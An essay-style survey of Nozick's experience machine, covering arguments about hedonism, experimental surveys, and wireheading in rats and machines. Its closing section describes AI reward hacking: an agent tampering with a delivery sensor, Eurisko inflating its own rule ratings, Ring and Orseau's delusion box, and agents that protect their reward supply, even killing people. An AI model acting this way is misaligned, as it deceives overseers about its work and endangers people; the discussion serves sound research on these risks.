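# Nozick's experience machine: the case against hedonism, wireheading, and what an AI should promote

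## The machine and the argument against hedonism

The experience machine is an imaginary device that gives people whatever experiences they want, indistinguishable from real ones, while their bodies float in a tank. The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) asked readers whether they would plug in, in *The Experience Machine*, a short passage of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He expected them to refuse, and for several decades philosophers treated that refusal as a refutation of hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself, and only pain bad in itself, for the person who feels it. Dan Weijers, a philosopher who later ran surveys on the question, listed twenty-eight scholars who had written that the argument succeeds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, ethics manuals came to present hedonism as surely false based on this one thought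 experiment.

### Wellbeing and the theories of it

Wellbeing is how good a life is for the person who lives it, which can differ from how morally good the life is. *In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein, 2000) gives the example of pleasure at another person's misfortune, which may make life better for the person who feels it even though it is morally ugly. Theories of wellbeing concern only what is good for someone in itself, so they exclude money, which is good for what it buys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the usual division into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories.

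Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, defines hedonism as the view that if two beings have felt exactly the same pleasures and pains, neither life went better than the other in any respect. The rationale is that nothing can help or harm you without affecting what your life is like to live. Bramble supports this with an argument about the dead. If fame could benefit people without affecting their experience, it could benefit them after they had died. But Van Gogh's enormous posthumous fame does not seem to have made his life any less unfortunate, so fame must affect a person's experience to benefit them. Bramble acknowledges that many philosophers have the opposite intuition about the dead, and they would reject the premise about Van Gogh.

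On a desire-satisfaction theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled, whether or not she feels satisfied. If you want people to read your novel and they do, your life goes better in that respect even if you never hear of it. On an objective-list theory, several things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person even if she neither enjoys nor wants them.

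Hedonism is one of several mental-state theories, according to which only how life feels from the inside directly affects wellbeing. A mental-state theorist can agree that winning a Nobel Prize is good for you, but would say it is good only because of the pleasure or other experiences it brings.

### Nozick's two versions

In the 1974 version, you are in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. You choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, compiled from research into other people's lives, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While you are in the tank, you do not know you are there. Anyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside, and Nozick sets aside the question of who would service the machines. He also dismisses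 the distress you might feel just before plugging in, since a few bad moments matter little compared with a lifetime of bliss.

The exits every two years are a flaw in the design. They let a reader refuse on hedonistic grounds, because coming out would be depressing. Nozick's second version, in *The Examined Life* (1989), has no exits. You enter for the rest of your life and do not remember having done so. An optional random device keeps the future uncertain, and the suppliers are friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy. Nozick also states his question more carefully here. He asks whether plugging in would be the very best life, or tie for best, not whether it would be better than a life of torture. He sets aside whether you could know you are not already plugged in, and whether the machine's world might count as real.

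Both versions assume that the machine works. Someone who refuses because the power might fail, or because the operators might be sadists, has changed the case, and Silverstein suggests letting such a reader sample the machine first. Duties to other people are harder to exclude from the case. To exclude them, the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) asks readers to imagine that they are the last person alive.

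Nozick gave three reasons for staying out of the machine. First, people want to do certain things, and often want the experience of doing them only because they want to do them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is "an indeterminate blob", and there is no fact about whether he is brave or kind. Third, the machine confines its user to a world made by humans, with no access to any deeper reality. Nozick thought this explained why people quarrel so fiercely over psychoactive drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a way to reach that reality.

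To test whether these reasons were complete, Nozick imagined further machines that supply what the experience machine lacks. A *transformation machine* turns you into any sort of person you would like to be. Nozick wrote that surely nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine, so something must matter besides experiences and character. That something might be making a difference to the world, but a *result machine* could produce any result in the world that you would have produced yourself, and that does not seem to be enough either. He was disturbed that all these machines live our lives for us. He suggested that people may want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality, which here means having true beliefs about the world and other people, really affecting them, and having real relations with them. He offered this only as a suggestion, based on his own judgments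 about the machines, and he has no argument against a reader who would willingly use the transformation machine and then the experience machine.

The 1989 text adds a case that involves no machine. A man takes pride in his art, his marriage and his children, but critics snicker behind his back, his wife has secret affairs and his children detest him. He never finds out. Few people would call his life wonderful just because it feels wonderful to him. He is happy because he believes that his work is admired and his family loves him, and he wants this to be true. The philosopher Shelly Kagan later used a similar story, about a deceived businessman, to compare two lives that feel exactly alike. The family and colleagues are sincere in only one of them, yet a hedonist must rate the two lives as equal.

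### From the refusal to the conclusion

It is less clear than one might expect what the argument is. Feldman (2011), in *What We Learn from the Experience Machine*, likens Nozick's original four paragraphs to a Rorschach test, since different readers find different arguments in them. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, gives the tidiest reconstruction:

1. Plugging in would not be best for you.
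2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for you.
3. So hedonism is false.

The argument is valid, and the second premise looks fairly safe, because the machine offers as much pleasure as anyone could want. A hedonist can still dispute it. Feldman has proposed a version of hedonism on which pleasures taken in truths add more to wellbeing than pleasures taken in falsehoods, so most of the machine's pleasures would be worth less. This avoids the conclusion, but it does so by bringing contact with reality back into the theory as something that multiplies the value of a pleasure.

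Most of the weight falls on the first premise, and on what people's unwillingness to plug in has to do with it. One way to connect them is by deduction:

1. Most reasonable people value contact with reality in itself, and not only for the pleasure it brings.
2. So contact with reality is good in itself for a person.
3. If hedonism is true, nothing except pleasure is good in itself for a person.
4. So hedonism is false.

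The step from the first line to the second fails because it infers what is valuable from what people value. Silverstein traces the appeal of this inference to the word "matters", which Nozick uses throughout and which can mean either that we care about something or that our wellbeing depends on it. Nearly everyone wants wealth, but some people live good lives without it. One might reply that people want wealth only as a means, and that what nearly everyone wants for its own sake is a safer guide. Silverstein responds by imagining a world in which tobacco companies have laced their cigarettes with a chemical so addictive that almost everybody wants to smoke, for its own sake, more than anything else. The smokers don't enjoy smoking and they turn down a cure, but it would be odd to conclude that smoking makes their lives good.

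The argument does better as an inference to the best explanation:

1. Most people would refuse the machine, although it offers them more pleasure than they can expect outside.
2. They refuse because contact with reality matters to them in itself.
3. The best explanation of its mattering in itself to so many people is that it is good in itself for a person.
4. So contact with reality is probably good in itself for a person, and hedonism is probably false.

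The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the most convincing form, and it handles the cigarettes well because in that world we know of a better explanation for the craving, the chemical. But the argument also fails if someone finds a better explanation for the refusal to enter the machine. One candidate is status quo bias, an unjustified preference for leaving things as they are. Lin (2016), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, concludes that the case gives some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't decisively rule it out, which is about as much as an argument of this form could show.

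### Which theories it threatens

The argument applies to every mental-state theory of well-being, not just hedonism. For example, one such theory says that your life goes well to the extent that you *believe* your desires are fulfilled. The machine can supply that belief as easily as it supplies pleasure, so if refusing to plug in is evidence against hedonism, it is equally evidence against this theory.

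Desire-satisfaction theory gives the expected verdict that most people should stay out of the machine, because they want to do things in the actual world and the machine would frustrate those desires. But it also implies that plugging in is best for the minority who want to. Bramble observes that when we meet such people, we tend to think they are mistaken about something other than their own preferences. If that reaction is sound, the machine is a problem for desire theories as well as for hedonism. If someone's desires concern only her own mental states, a desire theory has the same consequences for her as a mental-state theory would.

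In 1989 Nozick denied that the machine is defective because it fails to give us what we desire. He wrote that we desire contact with reality because it is important, and that it is important whether or not we desire it. This is an instance of a general objection to desire theories, which the Happier Lives Institute also records. The objection is that we want friendship and success because they are valuable, so desire theorists are wrong to explain their value by our wanting them.

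A desire theorist could accept the result for the few people it affects. Lowe and Stenberg (2017), in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, make the result harder to accept by asking whether someone who holds the theory should want to *form* a desire to plug in. Suppose a pill would leave you wanting nothing except life in the machine. All your desires would then be easy to fulfil, which is more than most people can hope for outside. The theory therefore seems to imply that everybody should take the pill, unless the theorist can explain why desires that come from a pill count for less. Objective-list theorists avoid this difficulty because they can put contact with reality, or knowledge and friendship, on the list.

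### Replies that need no survey

Silverstein offers the most developed reply on behalf of the hedonist. He accepts that people want contact with reality for its own sake, but explains this desire as a product of conditioning. Drawing on the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, he argues that desires grow stronger when they lead to happiness and fade when they lead to unhappiness. A person might take up philosophy because she enjoys it and end up wanting to do it even on days when she does not. Silverstein adds what the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the paradox of hedonism, that people who aim only at their own pleasure tend to miss it. The same conditioning therefore weakens the direct pursuit of happiness and strengthens desires for other things. On this account, people learn to want the truth because deception almost always leads to suffering. The machine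 is the one exception, so their desire for the truth is a poor guide to happiness there.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Silverstein's claim depends on psychological hedonism, the thesis that human motivation aims only at pleasure. It argues that refusing the machine is a counterexample to that thesis, since people turn down the more pleasant option. This objection seems hasty, because Silverstein's claim is about where desires come from, and he says that people now want many things besides happiness, some of them more than happiness.

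Bramble goes further and asks how a desire for reality would turn into the judgement that reality is good for people in general. He says he finds it obvious that plugging in would not be best, though he doubts that he has that desire. He also asks which intuitions about wellbeing would survive this kind of challenge. This last point is probably the most damaging, because the belief that happiness is good for us also rests on intuition, and Silverstein needs a reason to exempt it.

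Silverstein also makes a bolder claim, that hedonism best explains why all our desires trace back to happiness. But the origin of a desire is little evidence of its object's worth. A child may learn to read to win her parents' praise, but that doesn't make praise the reason reading is worthwhile. His case still gives us a reason for caution, because people formed their attitudes to deception in a world where deception hurts, and they are applying those attitudes to a thought experiment in which it does not.

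Silverstein also suspects that readers are not judging wellbeing. A life in the tank may be ugly, or unworthy of a human being, and still go very well for the person in it. Nozick's stipulation that everyone can plug in removes moral duties as a reason to refuse, but it doesn't rule out these other standards. The philosopher James Griffin insisted that he preferred reality because it would make his life better for him, not because it would be nobler. Silverstein points out that Griffin gave no argument for this, and it is hard to see what argument he could have given. People may not be able to tell by introspection whether they can separate the two judgements.

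In *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, Baber (2008) argues that asking what people would choose presupposes that getting what we prefer is what is good for us. Only someone who already accepts the desire-satisfaction theory should agree to the test, she says, so its result cannot support that theory or count against any other. Her objection would be fair if Nozick had argued that the machine is bad for us *because* we would refuse it, but he explicitly rejected that argument in 1989. On Bramble's reading, the question about choice is only meant to get readers to see that plugging in would not be best, and one could instead ask directly how good life in the tank would be. The inference to the best explanation does use preferences, but as evidence of what is good for us, without assuming that satisfying them is what makes it good.

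Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, rejects hedonism but defends the broader family of theories it belongs to. His view, which he calls experientialism, is that wellbeing consists of many goods, that all of them are experiences, and that pleasure is only one element in a good experience. If someone could give you the pleasure of hearing an orchestra without the sound, for example, you would feel cheated. He then discusses cases in which illusion seems to do no harm. A three-year-old who spends her life in the machine tasting chocolate cake is living badly, but she would live just as badly on real cake, because her experience would be just as narrow. A listener who seems to be sitting in a small hall, hearing Bach's sonatas for unaccompanied violin, loses nothing if there is no violin. And Kraut thinks it philistine to fault a devoted reader of novels for spending her days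 alone, changing nothing in the world, absorbed in people who never existed.

Kraut is persuasive about music and cake. His example of the novel reader is weaker, because she knows that Madame Bovary is fictional, whereas Nozick's deceived husband is wrong about the things he cares about most. Kraut admits that he has not dealt with false friends or with goods that come after death, which are the hardest cases for experientialism. As a fallback, he suggests that even if some goods lie outside experience, no amount of them could outweigh enough good experience.

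Kraut models this ranking on his answer to the British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, who held that an oyster-like life of faint pleasure would, if long enough, be better than any human life. Kraut denies this, however many thousands of years the oyster lives. But one can agree with him about the oyster and still resist the fallback, because the oyster case compares richer experience with poorer experience. It gives no reason to rank having a real friend below the feeling of having one.

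### What "contact with reality" covers

Kraut also complicates Nozick's side of the argument by observing that a good enough machine could give its user every word of a real book. Someone in the tank could then learn as much physics and history as anyone outside, and so know a good deal about the real world while having no effect on it. So how far being plugged in puts you out of touch with reality depends on whether there are other conscious people in there with you, how wrong you are about the simulated world and the world outside it, and whether you know where you are.

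The answers can vary independently. A chemist in the machine might work with simulated substances that behave regularly, and correctly work out their rules. She would be mistaken about what her laboratory is made of, but she would have made a discovery of a kind. If the machine instead fed her faked results and made her overlook the errors in her reasoning, her days might feel the same, but she would have understood nothing. If she remembered entering the machine and knew that the laboratory was simulated, she would not be deceived about her situation, but she would still affect nothing outside the tank.

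Nozick first describes his 1989 machine as one in which you are alone in your illusion. He then imagines a machine that gives everyone a matching part of the same illusion. He finds this less objectionable, but still objects because he wants what he shares with other people to be real. He also thought that a person on the machine would make no real choices. Bramble replies that the machine need not follow a fixed script. It could improve the options you seem to have and let you choose among them, which would partly answer Nozick's complaint that the machine lives your life for you.

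This bears on the second premise of the inference to the best explanation, that people refuse because contact with reality matters to them in itself. A woman who would turn down the solitary machine but follow her family into a shared one cares about company, and apparently doesn't much mind the tank. A physicist who would accept the tank if its simulated world had the true laws of nature cares about knowledge. Both refuse Nozick's machine, so counting refusals doesn't distinguish their reasons. If most refusals are like theirs, we have to explain several narrower attitudes rather than one widespread attitude to reality, and an explanation that discredits one of them may not discredit the others.

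## What surveys show about the choice

The inference to the best explanation depends on the claims that most people would refuse the machine and that they would refuse because they value contact with reality. The surveys philosophers have run since 2010 mostly support the first claim but cast doubt on the second.

### Waking up in the machine

If people refuse to plug in because they value reality, then people who discover that they are already plugged in should want to leave. Adam Kolber suggested this test in 1994, and Felipe De Brigard ran it in 2010. In De Brigard's scenario, reprinted in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure* (Buscicchi, 2021), a man called Mr. Smith comes to your door and tells you that neurophysiologists connected your brain to an experience machine by mistake, and that everything you have experienced so far came from a computer program. You can go back to your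 real life or stay connected, in which case he will erase your memory of the conversation.

De Brigard asked undergraduates to imagine they were already in the machine and to choose whether to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, the students had no previous exposure to philosophy. The groups, of 24 each, differed only in what they were told about their real life. Of those told it was in a maximum-security prison in West Virginia, 13% chose to leave. The figure was 50% for those told they were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 54% for those given no details. In a further version, participants were also told that life outside was not at all like the life they had had so far, and 59% wanted to stay.

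De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias. His best evidence for it is the Monaco group, half of whom turned down a real life in which they were rich.

The 13% figure that people usually quote comes from the prison group alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine, but doesn't mention the prison. Someone who cares a great deal about reality might still prefer a pleasant illusion to a prison cell. De Brigard also never tested Nozick's own version, so the comparison is with other students in another survey. With only 24 people in a group, a result of 50% is compatible with about 30% to 70% in the population they came from.

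Buscicchi answers the point about the prison by citing Hindriks and Douven (2018), who offered people the machine as an escape from a future of almost exclusively unpleasant experiences. Only 26% accepted, about the same as the 29% who accepted in an ordinary version. If the prospect of misery doesn't persuade people to enter the machine, it would be odd if it persuaded so many to stay. This is decent evidence that the starting point matters, although the prison scenario differs from this one in many other ways.

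Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that reversing the scenario also reverses the status quo bias. People now start in the machine, so any preference for leaving things alone favours staying there. De Brigard's method can therefore show that such a preference exists, but not what people would choose without it.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, restates the case and adds risk aversion as another reason for refusing to plug in. He also points to Second Life, an online virtual world whose users find meaning in simulated experiences. The title seems stronger than his data allow. In the group told nothing about their real lives, 54% still chose to leave the simulated life they knew. Status quo bias and risk aversion both push against that choice, so these people must have had another reason, and the obvious candidate is that they wanted their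 lives to be real.

### From your own life to a stranger's

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to build a scenario with no status quo to favour. In August 2012 he gave first-year marketing and philosophy students seven versions of the thought experiment, one to each student. The first version was Nozick's 1974 text, which De Brigard had left out, and 84% (66 of 79) of the students who received it refused the machine.

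Weijers also asked the students for their reasons, and many had not accepted the terms of the case. About a third of those who refused showed what he calls imaginative resistance, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 10% found the machine scary or unnatural, which he put down to overactive imagination. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that this second category is unfair, since artificiality is one of the things Nozick held against the machine. Excluding both groups doesn't change the result much, as about three-quarters of the remaining students still refused.

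Weijers then changed the scenario in three steps. He first removed distractions from it, while still asking students about their own lives. Next he asked them to choose for a stranger named Boris, on the theory that people judge a stranger's life more coolly than their own. Finally he split Boris's past evenly between reality and a machine, so that neither was the single status quo. Boris has just learned that he has been switching between the two without knowing it, and that nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now pick one for good, and he will not remember choosing. The students had to say which would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on everyone else. In this version 54.5% chose the machine.

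Rowland gives the size of this last group as 82, but Weijers's own notes put it at 77. The correct figure is 77, because the reported 54.5% matches 42 out of 77 and no whole number out of 82 rounds to it.

The steps contributed very different amounts. For each one, Weijers reports a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the change had no effect. It was 0.008 for the new wording and 0.015 for the switch to a stranger, so chance probably doesn't explain either difference. For the last step, which gave Boris a mixed past, it was 0.457. With groups of about eighty, that means roughly 52% had already chosen the machine for Boris before this step, which moved the result by two or three points.

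This is a problem because only the last step tests the effect of the status quo alone. A 2011 run gave more support for that effect. In that run, 48% (45 of 93) chose the machine for the ordinary stranger and 60% (75 of 124) for the stranger with the mixed past (p = 0.051). But the 2011 version told students that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, while the 2012 version said that they only felt as if they did. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) gives the three steps as 16, 12 and 12 percentage points, but the last figure fits the 2011 run, not the 2012 one. Removing the status quo therefore probably has some effect, but the evidence is weak. Most of the change came from the rewording and from asking people to choose for a stranger, and there are several possible reasons why people choose differently for a stranger.

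### Keeping your friends

One such reason is that Boris's friends are not yours. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that people in De Brigard's scenario who stay in the machine need not be biased, because leaving means losing everyone they know and the place they live, and it is rational to hold on to things of value. He surveyed a more varied group than De Brigard's, in two countries, and stressed that anyone who left would have to start life over. In his survey, 71% preferred to stay. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers accepts that this explanation fits both his own results and De Brigard's, but he leaves open whether the attachment is a bias or a rational preference.

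Smith also objected that nobody filling in a questionnaire can get into the state of mind of someone who really faces the choice. Weijers rejects this, and Buscicchi adds that a calm judgement is a better guide to value than a frightened one. That seems right for a question about what is good for people, but it means the surveys poorly predict what anyone would do if offered a real machine.

For his 2018 talk, Weijers tested the effect of relationships. He recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, and offered them a machine that holds one person. In it they would meet no real people, only improved copies of those they knew, and they would be free of illness and disability. Of 140 respondents, 42% said that accepting would be best for them. He then told a second group of 101 that all their family and friends had already gone into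 machines of their own and could never be contacted again, whether the respondent accepted or not. In this group, 68% accepted.

Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, because refusals fell from 58% to 32%. But the share of people who refuse doesn't measure how much any of them values reality. It is also unclear which theory of wellbeing the result supports. Both groups could have copies of their friends in the machine, so those who refused only while their real friends were still outside seem to have cared about the real ones. This counts against hedonism, because real relationships are part of contact with reality. But a world without your friends is also less pleasant, so a hedonist would expect more people to leave it. Some respondents may also have taken everyone else's decision to enter as a sign that the machine was a good idea.

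Weijers also looked at which people said they would plug in. In the first group, people with more interest in virtual reality and people who had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to say so. He did not correct for the large number of traits he tested, and neither of these two traits made a clear difference in the second group.

### Pills and professional philosophers

Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a daily pill, taken for life, that makes your experiences almost exclusively pleasurable without harming your health. Acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. Buscicchi considers the two cases incomparable, since someone on the pill still sees the world as it is and lives among real people. But that difference makes the comparison useful. If contact with the world matters to people, one would expect more of them to accept the pill. Still, 47% refused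 it, so people may reject Nozick's machine partly because they object to pleasure that doesn't fit their circumstances, or to artificial pleasure of any kind.

Training in philosophy does not seem to make judgements about the experience machine much more reliable. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 13% of professional philosophers said they would enter the machine and 77% said they would not, close to the split among Weijers's students. Guido Löhr compared philosophers with laypeople in 2018 and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia, found the philosophers' answers to different versions of the case only slightly more consistent. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople gave reasons that broke the rules of the case, and one philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son".

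Inglis reported the most lopsided result in 2021, from a survey at a Chinese university. Her survey described a machine that gives every sentient being constant pleasure, with no virtual world. Only 5.3% of respondents called this a good future that we should want to achieve. But she asked what the world should be like, so the answers could reflect moral views as easily as views about wellbeing.

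### Two equally pleasant lives

Some philosophers have responded by changing the question. If bias creeps in when people imagine moving from one life to another, the thought experiment can do without the move. Roger Crisp proposed in 2006 that we compare two complete lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in a machine. Lin's version, in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, has a man named Adam who lives a good life of the sort available in Western countries. Bill has exactly Adam's experiences, but a robot connected him to a machine at birth. His mother died in childbirth, and nobody else ever learned that he existed. The argument is short:

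1. Adam's life is better for him than Bill's is for Bill.
2. If hedonism is true, Adam's life is not better for him than Bill's is for Bill.
3. So hedonism is false.

Neither man changes his situation, so there is no status quo to prefer. Nobody depends on Bill, so he lets no one down. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer still suspect that a moral judgement influences this kind of comparison, because the person in the real world contributes something to that world. Bill's isolation doesn't remove that difference, but Lin finds their suspicion unreasonable.

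Rowland ran a survey matching this argument with 81 people from Mechanical Turk. The scenario is again about Boris, but he has had half of his best experiences in the machine and half in real life, and he will be equally happy in either. This time 73 people (90%) said that Boris should choose real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

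Rowland also suggests that Weijers's 55% may include people who think reality is good for us but pleasure is better, and who choose the machine when it offers enough extra pleasure. So we cannot read the 55% as a count of hedonists. Rowland finds support in De Brigard's figures, since far more people stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. The figures do give some support, but people who value both reality and pleasure should nearly all have left for Monaco. We still need status quo bias or Smith's point about relationships to explain why half stayed.

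Respondents could not answer that it makes no difference which life Boris chooses, which is what a convinced hedonist would think. The Internet Encyclopedia treats this as a mistake that severely undermines the study. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 respondents wrote that they would have picked such an option, and that indifferent people would have split about evenly between the two boxes. The written explanations are good evidence, but the point about an even split is weaker, because indifferent people may have a reason to break the tie in favour of reality.

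### The freebie problem

Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, describe a reason to choose reality that they call the freebie problem. When two options are the same except that one includes something extra, you should take that one even if you doubt that the extra is worth anything. Suppose that a life in the machine and a life in reality each contain 5 points of pleasure, and that reality adds 2 points of wellbeing if hedonism is false and none if it is true. Someone who is 95% sure of hedonism should expect the real life to be worth 5 + (0.05 × 2) = 5.1 points, compared with 5 for the machine. She should choose reality, and so should anyone who is less than completely certain of hedonism.

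We can compare her with someone who is sure that reality adds the 2 points, while making the machine more pleasant and keeping the real life at 5 points of pleasure.

| Pleasure in the machine | 95% sure of hedonism | Sure that reality adds 2 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Reality (5.1 to 5) | Reality (7 to 5) |
| 6 | Machine (6 to 5.1) | Reality (7 to 6) |
| 9 | Machine (9 to 5.1) | Machine (9 to 7) |

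Rowland's survey corresponds to the top row and Weijers's roughly to the bottom one. The two people disagree completely about wellbeing, but they would tick the same box in both surveys. Their answers would differ only if the difference in pleasure were modest. To find out how much people value reality, researchers would have to offer different groups machines of different pleasantness and see at what level the answers change.

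Buscicchi argues that equal comparisons would also refute every rival of hedonism. If two lives fulfilled the same desires but one had more pleasure, most people would prefer that one, so by the same reasoning desire-satisfaction theory would be false. So would any list of goods that leaves out another plausible good. This overstates the problem a little, because few people would think a life better because the person's house number was prime, even though nobody can be completely certain that a prime house number adds no value. Weijers and Nicholls therefore restrict the problem to extras that are plausibly valuable. But then we have to ask why reality is plausibly valuable, and part of the answer is presumably that Adam's life seems better than Bill's.

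Taken as an argument, however, Lin's version avoids the freebie problem. That problem is about which life to choose, while Lin asks which life is better, and the answers can differ. If two wallets hold the same amount of cash and one also holds a voucher that you are 95% sure has expired, you should take the wallet with the voucher but judge that the voucher is probably worthless. Similarly, someone who is 95% sure of hedonism should choose Adam's life but judge that it is probably no better than Bill's. If she judges that it *is* better, she is not just hedging.

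Weijers and Nicholls reply that in most cases choosing a life, preferring it and intuitively rating it higher are effectively equivalent. They describe intuitions as unlabelled positive or negative gut feelings, so a reader who feels drawn to Adam's life cannot easily tell whether it seems better or only seems the safer choice. That is plausible for someone working quickly through a questionnaire, but less convincing for a reader who has had the distinction explained and still thinks Bill is missing something. The problem is more serious for Rowland's survey, which asked what would be best for Boris to *do*. Its 90% result is the main survey evidence for Lin's first premise, but the result is about choice.

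Weijers and Nicholls suggest asking people to rate each life from 1 to 10 for how good it was for the person who lived it, so that respondents can rate two lives equally without having to tick a box for indifference. They would use this scale to compare a very pleasant life in the machine with a slightly pleasant real one, both unlike the respondent's own. They say it would be reasonable to believe that hedonism is false unless the vast majority rated the machine life higher. This is a demanding standard for hedonism. Barely half of Weijers's students chose the machine life for Boris, although it was also much more pleasant than the alternative.

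## Wireheading in people and in machines

Nozick's machine gives its user a whole apparent life, whereas Hindriks and Douven's daily pill gives only pleasure. Wireheading is the extreme case. It means stimulating a reward system directly, in a brain or a machine, instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage. The word comes from brain research, and AI researchers adopted it because a machine that learns from rewards might do the same.

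### Rats with a lever

In the early 1950s James Olds, a researcher at McGill University, was passing weak electric currents through rats' brains when he noticed that one rat kept returning to the place where it had received a current. He and Peter Milner let the rat switch on the current itself, and *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* reports that it worked for the current energetically and persistently. An x-ray suggested that the tip of the electrode was in or near the septal area, but they never verified this. The history *On ‘modified human agents’* recounts that later experiments found several more of these apparent "pleasure centres". Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, describes rats that crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, and that gave up food, water and sleep for the current until they died.

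Robert Heath reported experiments on people in 1963. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mention that effects like those in the rats occurred in patients treated for mental illness with brain electrodes.

A person in Nozick's tank believes she is writing a novel or making a friend, and her pleasure comes from what seems to be happening. Wireheading doesn't require this deception. A rat that presses a lever to stimulate its brain can see its cage and doesn't mistake the current for food or company. A human wirehead could know exactly where he was and what was causing the feeling. He would be out of contact with reality mainly because he had stopped doing anything in it.

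### Wanting and liking

The rat's behaviour shows that it will work for the current, but not that it enjoys it. It therefore does not establish the belief, reported by Yampolskiy, that direct stimulation is the most pleasurable experience possible. Neuroscientists now distinguish *wanting* a reward (being motivated to get it) from *liking* it (getting pleasure from it), and they have found that one can occur without the other.

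Much of the evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger crucial to electrical self-stimulation. By the 1980s the dominant theory was that dopamine produces the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, by researchers who once held this theory, explains why it fits addiction badly. Drugs can make the dopamine system more sensitive, so if dopamine caused pleasure, addicts would come to like their drugs more and could get the same enjoyment from smaller doses. Nobody thinks addiction works that way.

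According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet food and work harder for it, but changing dopamine does not reliably change their pleasure reactions. Similarly, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge reports in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that L-DOPA, a medicine that raises brain dopamine, does not increase people's ratings of pleasure. The dopamine surge caused by amphetamine poorly predicts how much people like the drug, but it does affect how much more of it they want.

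So a wirehead might press the lever all day and enjoy little of it. The evidence leaves this uncertain, since these experiments used drugs and food, and an electrode may well affect more than dopamine. But if it is true, the wirehead resembles the smokers in Silverstein's example, who crave cigarettes they don't enjoy. A hedonist would have no reason to recommend such a life, unlike life in Nozick's machine, which by stipulation delivers the experiences. A desire-satisfaction theorist would find it harder to explain what is wrong with the wirehead's life, because he keeps getting what he wants.

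### Altering the sensor

The machine version of the problem arises in reinforcement learning. In this method, a system called an agent tries actions and learns to take those that increase a number called its reward signal.

Suppose an agent's job is to deliver parcels, and a sensor counts the deliveries. If the agent does the job, it delivers 10 parcels and the sensor reads 10. If it alters the sensor, it delivers none and the sensor reads 100. An agent that maximises the reading will alter the sensor. An agent that predicts both outcomes and scores them by its present goal of delivering parcels will do the job, even if it correctly predicts that altering the sensor would produce the higher reading.

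Something similar happened in Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s. Eurisko could change its own rules, and it rated each rule by how often the rule had contributed to a good result. As Yampolskiy recounts, one rule earned a very high rating by only searching for highly rated rules and listing itself among the rules that had proposed them. Lenat solved this by putting the rating code where Eurisko could not modify it. Everitt and colleagues don't expect such barriers to hold as agents become more capable, and would rather design an agent that has no reason to get past them.

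### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which agents would wirehead if they could. They imagined a *delusion box*, a program, placed between the world and the agent's inputs, that the agent can rewrite however it likes. They compared four idealised agents that choose actions by the same method but have different goals.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its input, so it sets the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. It may try this even if it is unsure that the box exists. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and *r* the average reward it expects if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it. Trying the box is worth at least *p*. Not trying it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), which generously assumes that the agent would earn the full reward if there were no box. The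 agent will therefore try the box if *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), and possibly at lower values. When *r* is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

A goal-seeking agent whose goal is about its observations programs the box to show whatever counts as success. A prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its inputs easy to predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

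Ring and Orseau compare these agents with human drug users, but one can also compare them with the wirehead and the person in the tank. The reinforcement-learning agent changes only its reward and can still receive accurate information about the world, like a wirehead who knows where he is. The goal-seeking agent has to replace its observations, so it no longer receives accurate information about the world, which makes its situation much closer to the experience machine.

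Unlike the rats that starved at the lever, a machine might protect its supply of reward. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment can alter. Under some conditions, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, because its reward stays at the maximum as long as its program remains intact. Yampolskiy describes a more alarming version, in which a machine subdues or kills people because they might interfere with its reward. Ring and Orseau's agents are mathematical ideals that a real computer could at best approximate. The pair's argument concerns what follows from maximising a signal without limit, and it is weak evidence about how any existing system will behave.

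### Judging the future by the present goal

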